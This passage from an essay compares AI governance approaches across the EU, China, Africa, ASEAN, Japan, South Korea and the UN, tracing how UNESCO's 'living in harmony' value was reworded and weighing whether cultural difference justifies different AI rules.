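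Another ban covers AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. The Commission's 2025 guidelines say that schools may not use, for example, software that detects pupils' interest and attention. The classroom cameras would therefore probably be illegal in the EU even if every family had signed the consent form. The ban protects each child, but no child can waive it, so it works more like a shared limit than a personal right to refuse.

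Much of the Act does not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that the law firm Cooley dates to 27 July 2026, postponed the rules on high-risk systems, such as those that help select job applicants. The Slovenian regulator AKOS and the trade association Leaseurope give the new dates.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans, including those on social scoring and on inferring emotions at school and work |
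| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI that makes intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems built into products |

In December 2026, China's rules for AI companions are in force. European job applicants rejected by a recruitment system can't yet rely on the AI Act's main protections, though EU data protection law already gives them some rights.

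### Africa, Southeast Asia, Japan and South Korea

The African Union's Continental AI Strategy, adopted in July 2024, combines human rights and dignity with a principle of putting local needs first. Much of it is about what African countries need in order to benefit from AI, such as skills, data and computing infrastructure. The wrongs it covers therefore include exclusion, where a whole population gets systems that other people built for other languages and needs. This fits the African Charter's right of peoples to development. The strategy doesn't bind member states, and a person harmed by an AI system would have to rely on national law.

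Scholars of ubuntu have said more than the strategy about what relationships require of AI. In *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020), Sabelo Mhlambi criticises the idea that rationality makes someone a person, which he thinks has shaped AI and helped to justify excluding people. If people become persons through one another, he argues, a system that isolates them or concentrates power does harm even when it respects each user's choices. In *African Reasons Why Artificial Intelligence Should Not Maximize Utility* (2021), Thaddeus Metz objects to machines that decide only by adding up benefits and harms. Such a machine might sacrifice one person's dignity or a people's way of life for a larger total, and it would give no special weight to a user's own family. Metz finds dignity, which is usually associated with individual rights, in African ethics alongside group rights and duties to relatives.

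In February 2024, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) published its voluntary Guide on AI Governance and Ethics, written mainly for companies. Its seven principles, including transparency, fairness, human-centricity and accountability, resemble the European Union's, although ASEAN's members include democracies, monarchies and one-party states. Much of the advice is about management, such as how closely a person should supervise a system. A company could follow it without taking a position on whether an error wrongs a person or damages society, which may have made the guide easier for ten governments to accept.

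Japan's Social Principles of Human-Centric AI, from March 2019, start from dignity, diversity and sustainability. Under the first principle, AI must not infringe the fundamental human rights in Japan's constitution and international standards. South Korea's 2020 national guidelines also start from human dignity, and their ten requirements include human rights, privacy, the public good and solidarity. Neither text starts from harmony, although both countries share the Confucian heritage that is supposed to explain China's principles.

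Japan and South Korea have since chosen different kinds of law. Japan's 2025 AI law has no fines and relies on the government to investigate harmful uses and advise those responsible. South Korea's law took effect in January 2026 and sets duties for companies whose AI could seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. In a 2020 comparison of AI ethics in East Asia, Danit Gal found that South Korean texts tended to treat AI as a tool under human command and Japanese texts as a possible partner, with China somewhere in between.

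### What "fairness" means in different texts

Nearly all of these texts use the word "fairness" or a similar term, but they apply it to different things and offer different remedies. Australia's principles, which the Victorian Law Reform Commission also lists, separate fairness from "contestability", a process for challenging what an AI system has done.

| Text | What should be fair | What happens if it isn't |
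|---|---|---|
| China, 2019 principles | Opportunities, and the treatment of stakeholders | Developers should improve their technology and management |
| China, 2022 algorithm rules | Prices and other terms for consumers | Regulators can act against the company |
| EU, 2019 guidelines | The distribution of benefits and costs, and the treatment of individuals and groups | People should be able to contest the decision and obtain redress |
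| EU, AI Act | The results of high-risk systems | Companies must look for bias, and people can ask for an explanation of some decisions |
| Japan, 2019 principles | The treatment of people, and competition between companies and countries | People should get an explanation, and no company or country should abuse its dominance |
| ASEAN, 2024 guide | Results for different demographic groups | Companies should add safeguards voluntarily |
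| Australia, 2019 principles | Access to AI, and freedom from discrimination | People should be able to challenge the outcome |

Suppose a travel app charges a loyal customer 20% more than a new one for the same hotel room, because its software has learned that loyal customers rarely compare prices. This could count as unreasonable price discrimination under the Chinese rules of 2022. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a guide by lawyers at the firm Han Kun, lists such discrimination among the practices that the rules prohibit. Companies must also explain the basic logic of their recommendations and let users switch off personalisation. The AI Act has no specific rule against the higher price. EU consumer law requires the app to tell customers that software has personalised the price, but doesn't generally forbid personalised prices. In this case, the Chinese idea of fairness gives an individual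 consumer more protection than EU law does.

To find out whether it rejects more applicants from an ethnic minority, a lender needs to know applicants' ethnicity, which EU data protection law treats as sensitive. The Digital Omnibus extends the legal basis for processing such data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). European law here slightly limits each applicant's privacy rights to protect people from discrimination, and many of those who benefit will be other members of the minority.

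"Human-centred" also means different things in different documents. In the EU's guidelines it means that every human being has a unique moral status, which fundamental rights protect. In Australia's version it means respect for human rights, diversity and autonomy, while ASEAN's includes people's well-being, nutrition and happiness. In May 2026 China issued guidelines on the ethics of AI applications, which the World Internet Conference (2026) describes as combining "human-centered development" with human leadership over AI systems. If a ministry kept an AI system firmly under human control but used it to violate someone's privacy, the system might meet the requirement for human leadership but would fail the European and Australian requirements.

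### Claims against companies and limits on the state

Fung and Etienne described China's principles as guidance towards an ideal and the EU's as strict duties. They also expected China to regulate particular uses of AI once these had caused problems, which is roughly what happened. China's binding rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in 2022, those on synthetic media and generative AI in 2023, and those on AI companions in 2026. Du (2025), in *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI*, counted mentions of different ways of regulating in policy documents from 2017 to 2024. Binding legislation accounted for 37.9% of the mentions in Chinese documents, though this figure doesn't measure how much protection people get from the law.

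Labels for whole regulatory systems are not very reliable either. Du calls the EU's model rights-based, while the Digital Regulation Platform groups the EU with Singapore as risk-based and contrasts both with frameworks founded on human rights. The AI Act fits both labels, since it is meant to protect rights but places most of its duties on AI systems it classifies as risky.

Chinese law gives individuals rights they can enforce against companies. Under the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021, people can ask to see, correct and delete their data, and can sue a company that refuses. They can demand an explanation of an automated decision that greatly affects them, and reject a decision that software has made alone. Companies that seriously break the law face fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of their annual turnover. Guo Bing, a law lecturer, had already sued a wildlife park in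 Hangzhou that wanted to scan visitors' faces, and in 2020 a court ordered the park to delete his facial data and pay him 1,038 yuan.

China's Supreme People's Court has issued an opinion under which someone harmed by generative AI software must also prove that the provider was at fault (Yablonskaya, 2026, *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*). The more independently the software acts, the more care its provider must take, and the standard is stricter for robots.

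A text can set strong limits on companies but weak ones on the state, or the reverse. The *International Draft Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI systems (2023)*, from the G7 group of rich democracies, say that states must meet their obligations under human rights law, while companies' activities should be in line with United Nations guidance for business.

China's data law applies to state bodies, so Fung and Etienne's claim that Chinese privacy rules are aimed only at companies and criminals is no longer right. But officials don't have to tell people that they are collecting data if telling them would interfere with official duties, and when officials break the rules, higher or supervising authorities are responsible for ordering a correction. The companion rules have no article that limits what the police may do with the conversations that companies store.

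European governments have exceptions too. The AI Act does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. It restricts police use of live facial recognition in public places, but allows it for purposes such as finding missing people or preventing a terrorist attack. Each member state decides how far its public authorities can be fined.

Europeans can, however, challenge the state itself before an independent court. The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to combine data from different agencies and identify people who might be committing welfare fraud. Civil society groups sued, and in 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The government had to stop using SyRI. Guo Bing won a similar argument against a wildlife park, but Chinese courts answer to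 the Communist Party and cannot strike down legislation for violating human rights.

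## What happens to harmony when states negotiate one text?

China, the EU and Japan each wrote AI principles for themselves. UNESCO, the United Nations (UN) agency for education, science and culture, tried to write one set for the whole world, so it needed words that nearly every government would accept. Its first draft included a value called "Living in harmony", but the text its member states adopted in November 2021 has no value of that name. UNESCO published its drafts, so we can see what replaced harmony and what survived.

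A UNESCO recommendation is weaker than a treaty. According to UNESCO's *Toward a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020), a background paper for the experts who wrote the first draft, member states don't ratify a recommendation. UNESCO invites them to apply it and report on their progress, usually every four years. The paper also describes UNESCO as a platform that "brings different value systems together".

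### Three versions of one value

In March 2020 UNESCO appointed 24 independent experts from all its world regions, who finished the *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020) in May. "Living in harmony" is the fourth of its six values, after human dignity, human rights and leaving no one behind. It rests on the idea that each person is part of something larger, "which is diminished when others are diminished". Under this value, AI should avoid conflict and violence, and should not turn groups against each other or threaten people's harmonious coexistence with nature, because this would harm humankind "as a collective".

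A public consultation over the summer produced more than 50,000 comments, and the experts revised their text. The September version, UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), has four values and calls this one "Living in harmony and peace". It also requires more of people, who need an "organic, immediate, uncalculated bond of solidarity" and must always look for relations without conflict, "tending towards consensus with others". The classical Confucian idea of harmony leaves room for disagreement, so the draft is further from it than the shared word suggests.

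Governments then negotiated the text. UNESCO's *Draft Text of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which they agreed in June, gives the value a new name and much new wording.

| | May 2020 | September 2020 | June 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Living in harmony | Living in harmony and peace | Living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies |
| The greater whole | Is diminished when others are diminished | The same | "thrives when all its constituent parts are enabled to thrive" |
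| Relations between people | No conflict or violence | Peaceful and without conflict, tending towards consensus | Peaceful, tending towards care |
| What AI must not undermine | People's safety | People's safety | Freedom, autonomous decision-making, and the safety of people and communities |
| Why division is harmful | It harms humankind as a collective | The same | No reason given |
| Human rights | A separate value | A separate value | A separate value, and also a condition within this one |

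The change from consensus to care would matter most to someone who disagrees with everyone else. Suppose 29 of the 30 families in the imaginary school accept the attention scores and one refuses. Under the September wording, that family is an obstacle to consensus, and the others could ask it to give way for the sake of harmony. Under the June wording, the others should care about the family, and the software should not undermine its ability to decide for itself. The value of harmony in the September draft gave the family little support by itself, although the draft's protections for privacy and human rights would still have limited what the majority could do.

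The new sentence about the greater whole changes the idea of harm. In the first two drafts, an injury to one person is also an injury to everyone else, so a classmate could complain about a ranking that shames the slowest child. The classmate has a weaker argument under the June version, which describes when the whole does well but not how one person's suffering affects others. But the June version is more demanding in one way, because people need support and opportunities to thrive, and protecting them from injury may not be enough.

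### Where the idea came from

The British government asked for the source of the paragraph about the greater whole. UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021) names ubuntu as the inspiration. The rapporteur, Immolatrix Linda Geingos of Namibia, cited three scholars of African thought. One of them, Mogobe Ramose, holds that neither the individual nor the community can pursue its purposes without recognising that the two are bound together. The earlier wording closely resembles Desmond Tutu's account of ubuntu in *No Future Without Forgiveness* (1999), in which people belong to a greater whole and are diminished when others are humiliated.

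The main idea behind UNESCO's "harmony" was therefore southern African, so treating the loss of the word as a defeat for Confucianism is misleading. Some of the ubuntu material also survived. The text still describes people as interconnected and keeps the demanding sentence about a bond of solidarity, but without its references to consensus and harmony.

The preambles of both 2020 drafts also included a Chinese reference, Yi Zeng's Harmonious AI Principles, in a list of initiatives by companies, professional bodies and civil society. In June 2021 the governments moved this list to an annex of the rapporteur's report. The annex includes every other initiative on the list but not Zeng's principles.

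Geingos did not record who wanted to remove "harmony", or why. The change probably came before the governments met. By the end of 2020, 48 member states and two observers had sent written comments, and UNESCO's staff spent the next two months working them into the draft. At the end of April 2021, Global Partners Digital, an organisation that promotes human rights in digital policy, published *UNESCO's Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI*, which objects to the revised draft's requirement to ensure "just" societies. The value includes that requirement in the June text but not in the September one, so the new wording was probably already in the draft that governments received for their first meeting.

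One dispute during the negotiations did involve a related word, "harmonizing." The draft preamble said that ethical standards could help harmonize countries' legal norms on AI. Some governments objected that nobody had a mandate to do this, and that a variety of norms might lead to better ones. The final text refers to "developing" norms instead. The dispute was about making laws more alike, and the governments' objection was closer to Li's distinction between harmony and sameness than the original wording was.

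### What groups gained and lost

If individual rights had simply replaced harmony, the later text should have less to say about groups. In several places it has more.

- The September draft says that AI should harm no human being. The June text says that it should harm or subordinate no "human being or human community", and adds cultural harm to the list of harms.
- The September draft requires procedures to assess and prevent possible harm to people and the environment. The June text adds harm to human rights, to communities and to "society at large".

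Suppose a government plans to introduce an AI system that works only in the national language, which could lead speakers of a minority language to gradually stop using their own. Any one of them may find it difficult to show a personal injury. Under the June text, the government should still consider the damage to their community before it introduces the system.

At their first session, in April, governments disagreed about how the paragraph should describe harm to people and to communities, so they left it in brackets, which mark text they haven't agreed on. UNESCO records that they approved it in its original form in June.

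The September text protected privacy "both at the personal and collective level", but the June version cuts these words, so groups lose explicit protection. Collective privacy matters when data reveals something about a group without identifying anyone in it. For example, a health dataset without names might show that a village has a high rate of mental illness. Employers could then avoid hiring people from the village, including those whose records weren't in the dataset. A right that protects only personal data may not help them. But the June text adds a clause on respect for Indigenous peoples' "self-governance of their data", so it recognises a collective claim for some groups.

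The negotiations also weakened some individual rights. The September draft gave people a right to know when an AI system is making a decision. Some governments wanted to recognise only the rights listed in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and participants agreed to stop calling this knowledge a right. Privacy remained a right, although Britain and Singapore preferred the Declaration's wording, which protects people from "arbitrary interference" with their privacy. Participants also removed an explicit right to have personal data erased.

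In return, people gained a procedure by which they should be able to learn the reasons for a decision that affects their rights and put their case to a staff member who can correct it. This may help a rejected loan applicant more than a right to know that software was involved.

The June text also adds a sentence saying that AI "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". It ends the principle on proportionality, which also forbids uses of AI that violate human rights. Someone who cares mainly about relationships could support the sentence too, because people who know that the state is watching and scoring them have reason to be wary of their neighbours. But the principle defines neither term, so a government could accept UNESCO's sentence and insist that its own cameras are ordinary policing. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, sets out conditions that make a score illegal.

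The member states adopted the Recommendation on 23 November 2021. The published version, UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), has all of these passages as they were in June, except for small changes in grammar.

### How governments argued about rights

About 300 people, representing 102 member states and 49 observers, took part in the formal sessions in April and June. Delegates got through only a small part of the text in the first session, so governments held 12 days of informal consultations, in which they discussed more than 300 amendments to 108 paragraphs. The chairperson, Adam Al Mulla of Kuwait, asked them to propose only substantive amendments that were important to their countries. Many delegates withdrew proposals that nobody else supported.

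This procedure favoured the existing draft, because a government that wanted to change a sentence had to persuade most of the others. The 24 experts and UNESCO's staff therefore had a lot of influence over the final text, so it is not a direct measure of what governments believe.

The clearest dispute was over a paragraph that mentions local customs and religious traditions as well as the "precedence of human rights". Iran and Russia wanted to delete the words about precedence. If they had succeeded, a government could more easily have cited custom as a reason to limit a right. But Russia also wanted to delete the words about customs and traditions, so it wasn't simply defending tradition against rights. The other governments considered the paragraph a delicate compromise, and it stayed unchanged.

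Governments also disagreed about the relation between ethics and law. Some worried that the ethical principles would lead readers to think human rights law was out of date. The chair of the expert group assured them that nobody intended to replace the law, but they still insisted that human rights law be the most important source, with ethics as guidance for a fast-changing technology.

The June text applies this order to conflicts between its own values. Any limit on a human right must have a basis in law and be reasonable, necessary and proportionate. A government could not, for example, justify software that reads everyone's private messages just by saying that it keeps society peaceful. It would have to show that a less intrusive method wouldn't work, and that the benefit was worth the loss of privacy.

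Some governments made claims on behalf of whole countries. Iran and others wanted the text to mention the right to development, and as a compromise the preamble cites the UN's 1986 declaration on it. A few governments wanted more references to "peace, security and stability", but the meeting rejected these because the text already covered them. Iran also thought that states, as well as people, should be informed when an AI system makes a decision, since states are responsible for security, but the adopted paragraph mentions only people.

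Geingos named seven governments in her account of these disputes: Britain, Iran, Japan, Morocco, Poland, Russia and Singapore. She usually named a government because it had asked her to record its position, so China's absence doesn't mean it had no influence on the text. The positions she recorded don't divide between East and West. Britain and Singapore agreed about privacy, and the governments that opposed the precedence of human rights were Iran and Russia, neither of which has a Confucian tradition.

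### The objection to undefined words

GPD took part in the process from the first consultation. In its response to the May 2020 draft, GPD (2020) asked UNESCO to take out words that depend on the reader's own judgment and have no clearly agreed meaning between countries. Its examples included "quality of life", "fairness" and "moral values". It also proposed a new principle of respect for human rights as a foundation for the rest. GPD's summary of this response doesn't mention "harmony", but the same objection seems to apply.

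GPD argued in April 2021 that human rights law already covers most AI harms to people and societies, including discrimination and loss of privacy, and that a new ethical framework is unlikely to have the same standing with governments. Writing a separate ethical text also suggests that this law is unsuitable or insufficient. Some people turn to ethics in good faith, but others see it as a way to avoid their legal obligations. Undefined words make those obligations easier to avoid, because each state can interpret the words as it likes.

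A government might argue that a just society is one in which nobody insults the authorities, and that software that deletes critical posts therefore serves UNESCO's values. "Harmony" would be at least as easy to misuse, as criticism of China's "harmonious society" slogan suggests.

GPD assessed the final text in August in a second article also titled *UNESCO’s Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI* (2021). It thought that human rights now had a firmer place in the text and welcomed the wording on social scoring and mass surveillance. It still objected to "ethical values", "quality of life" and "just" societies. It acknowledged that the text doesn't allow anyone to define quality of life in a way that violates human rights, but complained that other undefined terms had no such protection. This isn't quite right for "just" societies, because the sentence containing that phrase also requires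 consistency with human rights and fundamental freedoms, so a government could not use it to justify deleting its critics' posts.

Declarations are also hard to write without any open terms. The Universal Declaration, for example, doesn't define "arbitrary" interference with privacy. But courts and UN committees have spent decades deciding what such words mean in actual cases, and no comparable body has done this for harmony. GPD's objection is therefore a strong warning about who will interpret a word, but a weaker reason to delete every undefined word.

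Deleting them also has a drawback. GPD says that human rights law "largely" addresses the challenges of AI, which suggests that it doesn't address all of them. If the cameras in the imaginary classroom made pupils and teachers trust each other less, a lawyer might struggle to name the right that this violates. Words such as "interconnected" and "solidarity" let people describe the harm, even if they can't take it to court.

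The Recommendation also asks governments to assess an AI system's effects on human rights and the environment, and its ethical and social implications. GPD feared that this "ethical impact assessment" might distract from assessments based purely on human rights. But damage to trust is more likely to come up in the broader assessment, if assessors talk to the people affected.

### People and countries at the United Nations

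UN member states have since adopted other texts on AI. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted a resolution led by the United States on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, which calls on states and others to stop using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law. In July 2024 it adopted a resolution led by China, mainly about helping developing countries build the skills and infrastructure they need for AI. Both were adopted without a vote. They don't contradict each other, but the American-led text puts more weight on the harm AI may do to people, and the Chinese-led one on countries that may not get access to it.

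The Global Digital Compact, which the General Assembly adopted in September 2024, addresses both concerns by committing governments to close digital divides and protect human rights online. It also promised a scientific panel on AI and a yearly meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Delegations from 163 countries came to the first meeting, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

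The EU and China described their priorities there in different terms. In its statement, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the EU said that its approach puts individuals and their dignity, rights, freedoms and well-being at the centre. China's ambassador, Jia Guide, asked governments to start from inclusiveness and universal benefit and to concentrate on building capacity. According to *China's Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, he also said that "digital sovereignty" gives countries the right to choose AI products without pressure to take sides.

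A country's freedom to choose its suppliers is different from harmony among its people. A state with complete digital sovereignty could still buy software that sets neighbours against each other. When diplomats contrast individual rights with collective interests, the collective is often a state, and families and local communities may have no one to represent them.

The American position had changed since 2024. In February 2026 the White House adviser Michael Kratsios told a summit in New Delhi that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI (AFP, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026). *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the American speaker in Geneva stressed adoption, economic growth and the protection of liberty. The government had changed in those two years, but American culture can't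 have changed much, so a country's position at the UN is poor evidence of how its people think about AI.

Other speakers did raise culture. Gabon's digital economy minister, Marc-Alexandre Doumba, said that Western culture and values have largely shaped AI, according to the UN's automatic transcript. He proposed adapting AI to local and regional conditions, because people trust what relates to their own way of thinking. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, combined the two frames when he warned of an experiment "on our own societies" taking place "without consent", as quoted by the UN. Consent usually comes from individuals, but he applied the idea to whole societies.

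The organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions before the meeting. According to Tanner and colleagues, governments put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. This division doesn't depend on whether a country is individualist or collectivist. Many governments represent countries with little computing power, so they have an obvious reason to want more.

The outcome was a summary by the two co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia. The UN lists the four areas in which they saw "emerging convergence":

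- AI has great promise for development, but countries must weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Unequal infrastructure, data and skills still determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
- Everyone must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout the life of an AI system.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

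Harmony and solidarity are not among these points, and culture appears only in a list of AI's implications. The point on human rights is also weaker than UNESCO's text. UNESCO's members agreed that governments and companies "must respect" human rights instruments, but the co-chairs wrote that respecting these rights "must be considered".

Civil society groups had asked the co-chairs to include prohibitions on social scoring and biometric mass surveillance, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*. The four points include neither prohibition, although UNESCO's members had accepted similar wording five years earlier.

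Governments argued over UNESCO's text for weeks before adopting it. GPD's *UN AI Governance* notes that nobody negotiated the co-chairs' summary, which reduces its political weight. No government had to accept the summary's sentence on human rights, so we can't tell how many would have tried to change it, as Iran and Russia did with UNESCO's text in 2021.

The next Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027. China is meanwhile setting up a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai. Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries have signed the agreement to establish it. Governments that dislike the wording in one forum may soon be able to take their proposals to another.

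## Is cultural difference a reason for different rules or an excuse?

Gabon's call for locally adapted AI and China's call for digital sovereignty could both rest on the same argument:

1. People in different societies hold different values.
2. Rules are legitimate only if they fit the values of the people who live under them.
3. So the rules for AI should differ between societies.

The argument that cultural difference justifies different rules sounds reasonable when a small country uses it against a foreign company, but less so when a government uses it to explain why its citizens don't need privacy.

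### Testing the argument

People in different societies do hold different values, but the differences are often too small to justify very different rules. Chinese participants in the experiment by Carroll and colleagues gave privacy less weight but still wanted it. That might justify lighter penalties or simpler consent forms, but not a complete lack of protection. A United Nations University article goes further, arguing that cultures' ethical judgments are more alike than different, with honesty and compassion among its examples. But people who agree on such general words can still disagree over, for instance, whether a medical chatbot should tell a dying patient the truth or tell the family first.

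Countries that share the same values can also have different rules. *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI* (Prabhakaran, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) discusses the right to health, which international law defines as a right to the "highest attainable standard". The attainable standard depends on how much money and how many doctors a country has. A country with very few eye specialists could reasonably approve a screening program that a country with plenty would reject, and both would be honouring the same right.

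A rule is not right just because most people in a society believe it is. If most people in a town think that facial recognition should treat a minority as suspects, the minority can still have a justified complaint. The claim that legitimate rules must fit people's values is therefore mistaken if it means that whatever most people in a society believe is right for that society.

It may also mean that people should have a say in the rules they live under. That is much more plausible, but it is itself a universal principle, and it applies within countries as well as between them. A government that tells foreigners not to impose their values on its people has to explain why it may impose its own on a province, a religious minority or a single family that disagrees. Under this principle, the government should consult people and protect dissenters, so it can't set whatever rules it likes.

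The argument is also about a people's values, but governments usually make it. An elected government has a better claim to speak for its people than an unelected one, though neither can speak for all of them.

### The "Asian values" debate

Governments had a similar argument about human rights in the 1990s. Sen's *Human Rights and Asian Values* (1997) describes the 1993 World Conference on Human Rights in Vienna, where Singapore's foreign minister warned that universalism could do harm if people used it to hide real diversity. A spokesman for China's foreign ministry said that "individuals must put the state's rights before their own".

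The best-known advocate of "Asian values" was Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's prime minister from 1959 to 1990. He made his case in interviews that the journalist Nathan Gardels reprinted in *The Sage of Singapore*. Lee said that East Asians put the group's interests before the individual's, and that this supports the total effort a poor country needs to develop quickly. He argued that people absorb their values "through the mother's milk", so a resolution in the US Congress won't change them. He saw censorship as a community's way of showing disapproval, and thought that only the top 3 to 5% of a society could handle a free clash of ideas. He blamed crime and broken families in the United States on too much individualism.

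Lee thought societies would reject Western values that threatened their survival, but he was not a strict relativist. He accepted that some Western values might prove superior, and he expected Europeans, East Asians and Americans to reach something close to universal norms within a hundred years. He also complained that Confucian communitarianism had degenerated into nepotism and corruption in mainland China. Much of his case therefore depends on results, which can be checked against evidence.

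Amartya Sen, an Indian economist and philosopher, thought Lee's evidence was selective. Singapore and China had grown fast under authoritarian governments, but the fastest-growing country in Africa was Botswana, a democracy. Some statistical studies found a weak negative link between political rights and growth, and others found a strong positive one. The policies that had made East Asia rich, such as schooling, land reform and openness to trade, did not require silencing critics.

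Sen also argued that political rights help prevent disasters. He said that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press, because a government that ignores hunger there faces criticism and can lose elections. By contrast, China's famine of 1958 to 1961 killed between 23 and 30 million people. Governments that automate decisions need criticism for the same reason. Australia's "robodebt" scheme used averaged income data to demand money from welfare recipients who often owed nothing. It ended after recipients complained, journalists reported their stories and lawyers went to court. That took more than three years, so freedom to complain doesn't guarantee a quick response.

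Sen argued from history that neither freedom nor order belongs to one continent. He separated the idea that freedom matters from the idea that everyone should have it. Aristotle valued freedom but did not think women and slaves should have it. In the third century BCE, the Indian emperor Ashoka had inscriptions carved in stone calling for respect towards all religious sects. In the 1590s the Mughal emperor Akbar let people change their religion, while the Inquisition was active in Europe. Akbar's tolerance had limits, since the same decrees required that a Hindu woman who had left home for a Muslim lover be returned to her father by force.

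Confucius advised telling a ruler the truth even if it offended him. When a governor praised a man who had denounced his father for stealing a sheep, Confucius replied that among his people, fathers and sons covered up for each other. Advocates of Asian values tend to praise loyalty to the family and obedience to the state together, but the two can conflict. An AI home assistant that overheard the father and informed the police would serve the state, but Confucius would presumably have objected.

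Kim Dae Jung, a South Korean opposition leader who became president in 1998, replied to Lee in *Is Culture Destiny?* (Kim, 1994). He called Lee's view of Asian cultures "self-serving" and quoted the Confucian philosopher Mencius, who ranked the people above the king and defended their right to overthrow a bad ruler. Kim used history selectively too, praising the fair laws of China's first emperor, whom Chinese tradition remembers for burning books.

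South Korea's later history is better evidence than either man's quotations. Lee told Gardels that American principles had not yet succeeded in Taiwan, Thailand or South Korea, and that Singapore would copy these countries if they became better societies than Singapore within five or ten years. South Korea and Taiwan have since remained democracies and become rich. Singapore is also rich, so this doesn't prove that democracy produces better results, but it is hard to argue that East Asian culture makes democracy unworkable.

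Sen did not think ancient texts could settle the matter. A right not to be tortured would be no weaker if Ashoka had never lived. His main reply to the charge of Western interference was that "the people whose rights are being disputed are Asians", and that the West's past crimes can't cancel their claims.

### Culture as an excuse in AI governance

The philosopher Pak-Hang Wong applied this problem to AI in *Cultural Differences as Excuses?* (2020). He describes two ways someone with bad intentions can use culture to avoid an ethical demand. They can claim that the local culture lacks the value in question, such as privacy, or that it has a conflicting value, such as a belief that state intervention is good.

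Evidence can weaken both claims. China's data protection law would make little sense in a society that placed no value on privacy. People may sincerely believe in state intervention, or trust their government, without supporting surveillance.

Many people answer such excuses by appealing to human rights, which are meant to hold everywhere, but Pak-Hang Wong thinks this answer is incomplete. In his view, supporters of a human rights approach to AI have mostly ignored cultural differences, although human rights theorists have discussed them for decades. The approach may not apply straightforwardly outside the West, and its supporters need to explain what role culture should play. Wong therefore wants to include cultural values in the approach, for both philosophical and practical reasons.

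Mark Coeckelbergh (2025), a philosopher in Vienna, agrees with this criticism of human rights and proposes ethical pluralism in response. Pluralists hold that cultures share some core values but may interpret them differently, and that people find common ground through continuing dialogue instead of fixing it in advance. Human rights could be part of that common ground without being all of it. Pluralism does not settle who takes part in the dialogue. If only governments send delegates, the official who uses culture as an excuse also represents that culture. Coeckelbergh wants to include under-represented groups but doubts that nationalist governments will listen to them. As a fallback, he suggests a minimal agreement based on self-interest, because every country would be worse off without any rules.

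Powerful people can use universal words such as "dignity" as excuses, just as they can use "harmony." Coeckelbergh cites *Why dignity is a troubling concept for AI ethics*, a critique in which Rueda and colleagues found that people had appealed to human dignity both to defend care robots for the elderly and to oppose them. The paper also traces the concept to Western philosophy and Christian tradition and questions whether it can be a universal category.

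### The case against starting from rights

Someone can reject authoritarian governments' excuses and still object to making individual rights the starting point for global rules. One reason is who has written such rules. Only four African countries belonged to the United Nations when it adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, and several of the states that voted for it still ruled colonies. Corrêa and colleagues found that today's AI principles also come disproportionately from North America and Western Europe.

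Being invited to the negotiations may not be enough. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* connects AI rules to the colonial practice of forcing one people's culture on another. Colonial rule also disrupted the concepts people use in moral reasoning, so some people enter international forums at a disadvantage. People suffer what philosophers call hermeneutical injustice when they can't make sense of a wrong, or make others understand it, because the shared vocabulary has no words for it. For example, if a complaint form lists only privacy, safety and discrimination, a village elder who objects to a machine reciting prayers has to file the objection under a category that doesn't fit or not file it at all.

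Another objection is that rights leave out duties and relationships. Buljan (2025) argues that human rights assume an autonomous, rational individual, whereas in the Chinese tradition people realise their potential in a community, through values such as family loyalty and ritual. Desmond Tutu put the ubuntu view more strongly in *No Future Without Forgiveness*: "Social harmony is for us the *summum bonum*—the greatest good." He had spent much of his life fighting for the rights of black South Africans, so he evidently didn't think harmony required people to put up with injustice.

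But the two can conflict. After apartheid, Tutu chaired a commission that could grant amnesty to people who fully confessed to political crimes, and the amnesty stopped their victims from suing them. The family of the murdered activist Steve Biko, with others, argued in court that this took away their right to have a judge hear their case. The Constitutional Court ruled against them in 1996, relying on a passage in the interim constitution that called for ubuntu and for amnesty. The decision may have benefited the country, but these families gave up more for it than most.

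In *Making Kin with the Machines* (2018), Indigenous writers Jason Edward Lewis, Noelani Arista, Archer Pechawis and Suzanne Kite draw on Hawaiian, Cree and Lakota thought to ask how AI might belong to a circle of kin that extends beyond people. They hope people will learn to treat it "respectfully and reciprocally" instead of as a tool or a slave. Most official principles start from the opposite idea, that AI should stay under human control. The four writers don't claim to represent all Indigenous peoples.

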